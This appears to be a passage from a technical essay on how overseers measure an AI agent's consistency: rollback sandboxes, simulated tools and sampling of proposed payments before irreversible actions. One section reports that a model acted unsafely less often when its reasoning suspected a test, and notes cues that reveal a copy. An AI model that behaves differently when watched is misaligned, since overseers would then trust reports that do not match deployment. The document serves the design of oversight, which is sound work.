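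The test doesn't establish that full reruns are better, either. On the same tasks, trajectory equivalence across three full reruns scored 0.65, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.81. Counting the agent's tool calls scored 0.69 without any sampling.

Matching on names ignores each action's details, as action-set consistency does, so an overseer of payments would also need to compare the recipient and the amount.

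Even with a better comparison, averaging agreement over steps can hide an early mistake. Suppose an agent opens the wrong client's file 20% of the time at step 2 of 50 and is otherwise completely predictable. In a run where it opens the wrong file, the samples match its action 20% of the time at step 2 and always at the other 49 steps, so agreement averages 98.4%. In a run with the right file, the average is 99.6%. Decisions after step 2 look stable because every sample builds on the file already open, even as the damage accumulates. Full reruns would reveal the problem, since 80% of them would open a different file.

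Using the lowest agreement in the run would separate these two cases (20% and 80%), but it would also flag harmless choices, such as which of two equivalent searches to do first. Because nobody executes the samples, they also can't show whether the agent would recover from a mistake. If the agent nearly always notices a wrong file when the client's name doesn't match, disagreement at step 2 exaggerates the risk.

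Small differences at each step can also add up to large differences between runs. The sampled action names matched 92% of the time on average, and the runs had about 13 decisions each. If each decision matched independently at that rate, a rerun would repeat all 13 about a third of the time.

Full reruns have a different weakness, because the simulated customer varies along with the agent. GPT-4.1-mini played the customer at a temperature of 0, but it could still respond differently if the agent worded a question differently. Bouchard and Chauhan also told the model that judged trajectory equivalence to treat two runs as different if the customers made substantively different requests. Differences between the customers could therefore make the agent look inconsistent. Holding the transcript fixed avoids this problem, but the comparison then leaves out what would have happened next.

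### Snapshots and rollback

A restored copy has to include both files and running programs. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that if an overseer restores only the files, a program that is still running may have file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. If the overseer restores only the programs, they may rely on files that have since changed.

DeltaBox is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent can run commands. It saves time by recording only what has changed since the last snapshot. In tests on software-engineering tasks, an average step changed 12% of the programs' memory and about 0.005% of the files. The table compares DeltaBox's speed with that of two existing sandboxes and a simple method that copies the files and repeats the agent's earlier actions.

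| Method | Snapshot | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Copying files and repeating actions | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox takes its snapshots while the agent is waiting for the model, so they don't delay the run. When agents searched for solutions by repeatedly returning to earlier states, DeltaBox spent 1% to 2% of the total time managing snapshots, compared with 39% to 51% for the other systems. If everything the agent can change is inside the sandbox, the main resource a rerun uses is therefore the model's computation.

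Remote services are harder to restore. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) intercepts an agent's requests to such services and records how to undo them. Before the agent changes a database, for example, Planarian saves the affected rows so it can restore them. It rejects requests that it can't make reversible. Snapshots and rollback added 1% to 3% to the time agents took on system and database administration tasks. For remote services, the prototype supports only database commands.

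Undoing changes is less useful for measuring uncertainty than for recovering from mistakes. Some services can undo a change but can't provide separate copies of their data. Planarian cuts copied agents off from these services so that the agents don't interfere with each other. To sample several runs that use such a service, the overseer would have to run the agent, undo its changes and run it again, and each run would affect the live service until its changes were undone.

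Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent can see. That assumption fails in the shared repository, where a colleague may build on the agent's edit before the overseer undoes it. For the payment agent, a refund might return the money, but the supplier might already have shipped the goods.

The overseer also has to restore the agent's conversation. After a rollback, Planarian leaves the earlier attempt in the conversation so that the agent can learn from it. That helps the agent finish the task, but a rerun that starts with a record of the first attempt isn't an independent sample.

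Restoring only the conversation can be dangerous. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines 12 systems for saving and resuming agents, some of which save the conversation and the agent's progress but not its files or running programs. One of these, LangGraph, repeats all tool calls after the chosen checkpoint when it resumes. If the checkpoint comes before a payment, resuming could send it again.

An overseer doesn't need a snapshot before every action. *TideSand* (2026) describes a system that took snapshots before fewer than 3% of tool calls and increased processor use by less than 2%. The system chooses calls that might overload the machine, but an overseer could choose risky actions instead. After a rollback, TideSand gives the agent the same tool call, so an overseer who wanted a new sample would have to make the model choose again.

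An overseer can't save the whole web but can save the pages an agent reads and show them to later runs. This works until a rerun opens a page that the first run didn't. The overseer then has to either simulate that page or fetch its current version, which may be inconsistent with the saved pages.

### Simulated tools

A language model can simulate an agent's tools. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to let an agent rehearse a task before using the real tools. Fixed rules check each call's format, and a language model checks that the call's contents make sense, writes a plausible reply and updates a summary of the task's state. If a rehearsal succeeds, the agent receives the plan as guidance for the real attempt. Rehearsals raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a function-calling benchmark from 76.9% to 84.6%. An overseer could use the same simulator to run an agent several times and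 measure agreement between the runs.

To check the simulator, Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge the same GPT-4o solutions with real and with simulated tool results. The judge recognised 96.7% of successful solutions with real results and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures with either. Because the tool calls were identical in both conditions, the test doesn't show whether an agent would make the same choices after reading simulated results.

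*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a stricter test, found much larger errors. It gave seven models the exact state of an environment, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the reply and the new state. The models predicted the state correctly 99% to 100% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. A single wrong field counted as a failure, even if it was a timestamp that the model couldn't have known. The models also answered without reasoning first, so current models that reason may do much better.

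These errors can be hard to notice. On calls that changed at least three things, when four of the models got the state wrong, their replies were still exactly right 50% to 64% of the time. For example, a simulated payment tool might reply that the payment went through but leave the invoice marked unpaid. If the agent checks the invoice later, it may pay again, and the overseer will see a failure that the real tool wouldn't have caused. Because every rerun uses the same simulator, they may all produce this false result.

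Simulators written as ordinary code can avoid some of these problems. *MCP-Persona* (2026) builds them by first exploring how the real tools behave. It compares simulated and real versions of 14 tools from Lark, an office application, on 50 recorded interactions, starting both from the same state. The simulated replies were about three times as similar to the real ones as replies from a simulator based only on documentation, which tended to give generic error messages. Writing and testing code takes more work, but it makes sense for a bank whose agents use the same few tools thousands of times a day.

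### When the model can recognise the copy

Even an accurate copy can mislead the overseer if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. *SayDo* (2026) examines models that control simulated robots. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 39% of the others. The gap doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer, and *SayDo* reports no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that it was in a test and that refusing might be correct, but it went ahead.

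If the difference were causal and the model recognised every copy, the copies would often falsely reassure an overseer. Three independent copies would all be safe 44% of the time at the lower rate and 23% at the higher rate. The overseer should therefore compare the copies with the original run as well as with each other. If the original deleted a file and none of the copies did, that disagreement is a reason to look closer.

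More realistic copies should reduce this problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), models showed signs of recognising a test much more often in traditional evaluations than in simulated deployments, where the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describes a test environment whose runs none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. A restored copy of the bank's own system may be even harder to recognise as a copy, unless a detail such as a blocked network connection or an old date reveals it.

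### Sampling before an irreversible action

Oh and colleagues say agents need uncertainty estimates partly because some commands are irreversible, and they argue that comparing repeated runs is too expensive for long tasks. These points might suggest that sampling can't protect against irreversible actions, since an agent can't send the same payment several times to see whether the results agree.

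The overseer can't execute the samples in this case, but can still draw them before the agent acts. When the agent proposes a payment, the system can hold it, sample ten more proposals from the same transcript, and compare the recipients and amounts. If they match, the original payment goes ahead; otherwise, a person checks it. At the earlier prices, ten proposals of 500 tokens each cost five cents, compared with $2.50 for sampling at all 50 steps. The samples can run in parallel, so the delay may be only a few seconds.

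Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the proposed action is wrong and $L$ the loss if it goes ahead. Sampling flags a share $d$ of wrong actions and a share $f$ of right ones, and a reviewer stops a share $r$ of the wrong actions that reach them. If sampling and the delay cost $c_s$ and a review costs $c_r$, sampling pays for itself when

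$$p\,d\,r\,L > c_s + \big[\,p\,d + (1-p)\,f\,\big]\,c_r$$

Suppose 2% of payments are wrong, sampling flags 40% of those and 5% of the correct ones, and reviewers stop 90% of the wrong payments they see. Sampling costs five cents per payment, and each ten-minute review costs $6.67. Sampling then pays for itself if a wrong payment would lose more than about $60. If the delay from sampling also costs the bank a dollar on every payment, the threshold rises to about $200.

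Without that extra cost, having a person check every payment is better than sampling when a mistake would lose more than about $580. Sampling is the best choice only between these two thresholds, and that range depends on how well sampling detects wrong payments. If it flagged wrong payments no more often than right ones, it would never be the best choice. The airline experiment doesn't show how well sampling detects wrong payments, because it ranked whole runs by the names of their actions and didn't check the details of individual payments.

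The few seconds that sampling takes can also matter more than the money it costs. An agent that blocks stolen cards should probably block first and check afterwards, since staff can unblock a card but may not be able to recover stolen money.

Sampled proposals can agree even when the invoice is forged, so the system should also check the account number against the supplier's existing record. Sampling immediately before an action also works poorly if the agent made the important decision much earlier. For example, after a coding agent has spent 40 steps on an edit, nearly every sample may propose merging it into the shared repository. The overseer would learn more by rerunning the whole task in fresh copies of the repository before the merge and running the same tests on each version.
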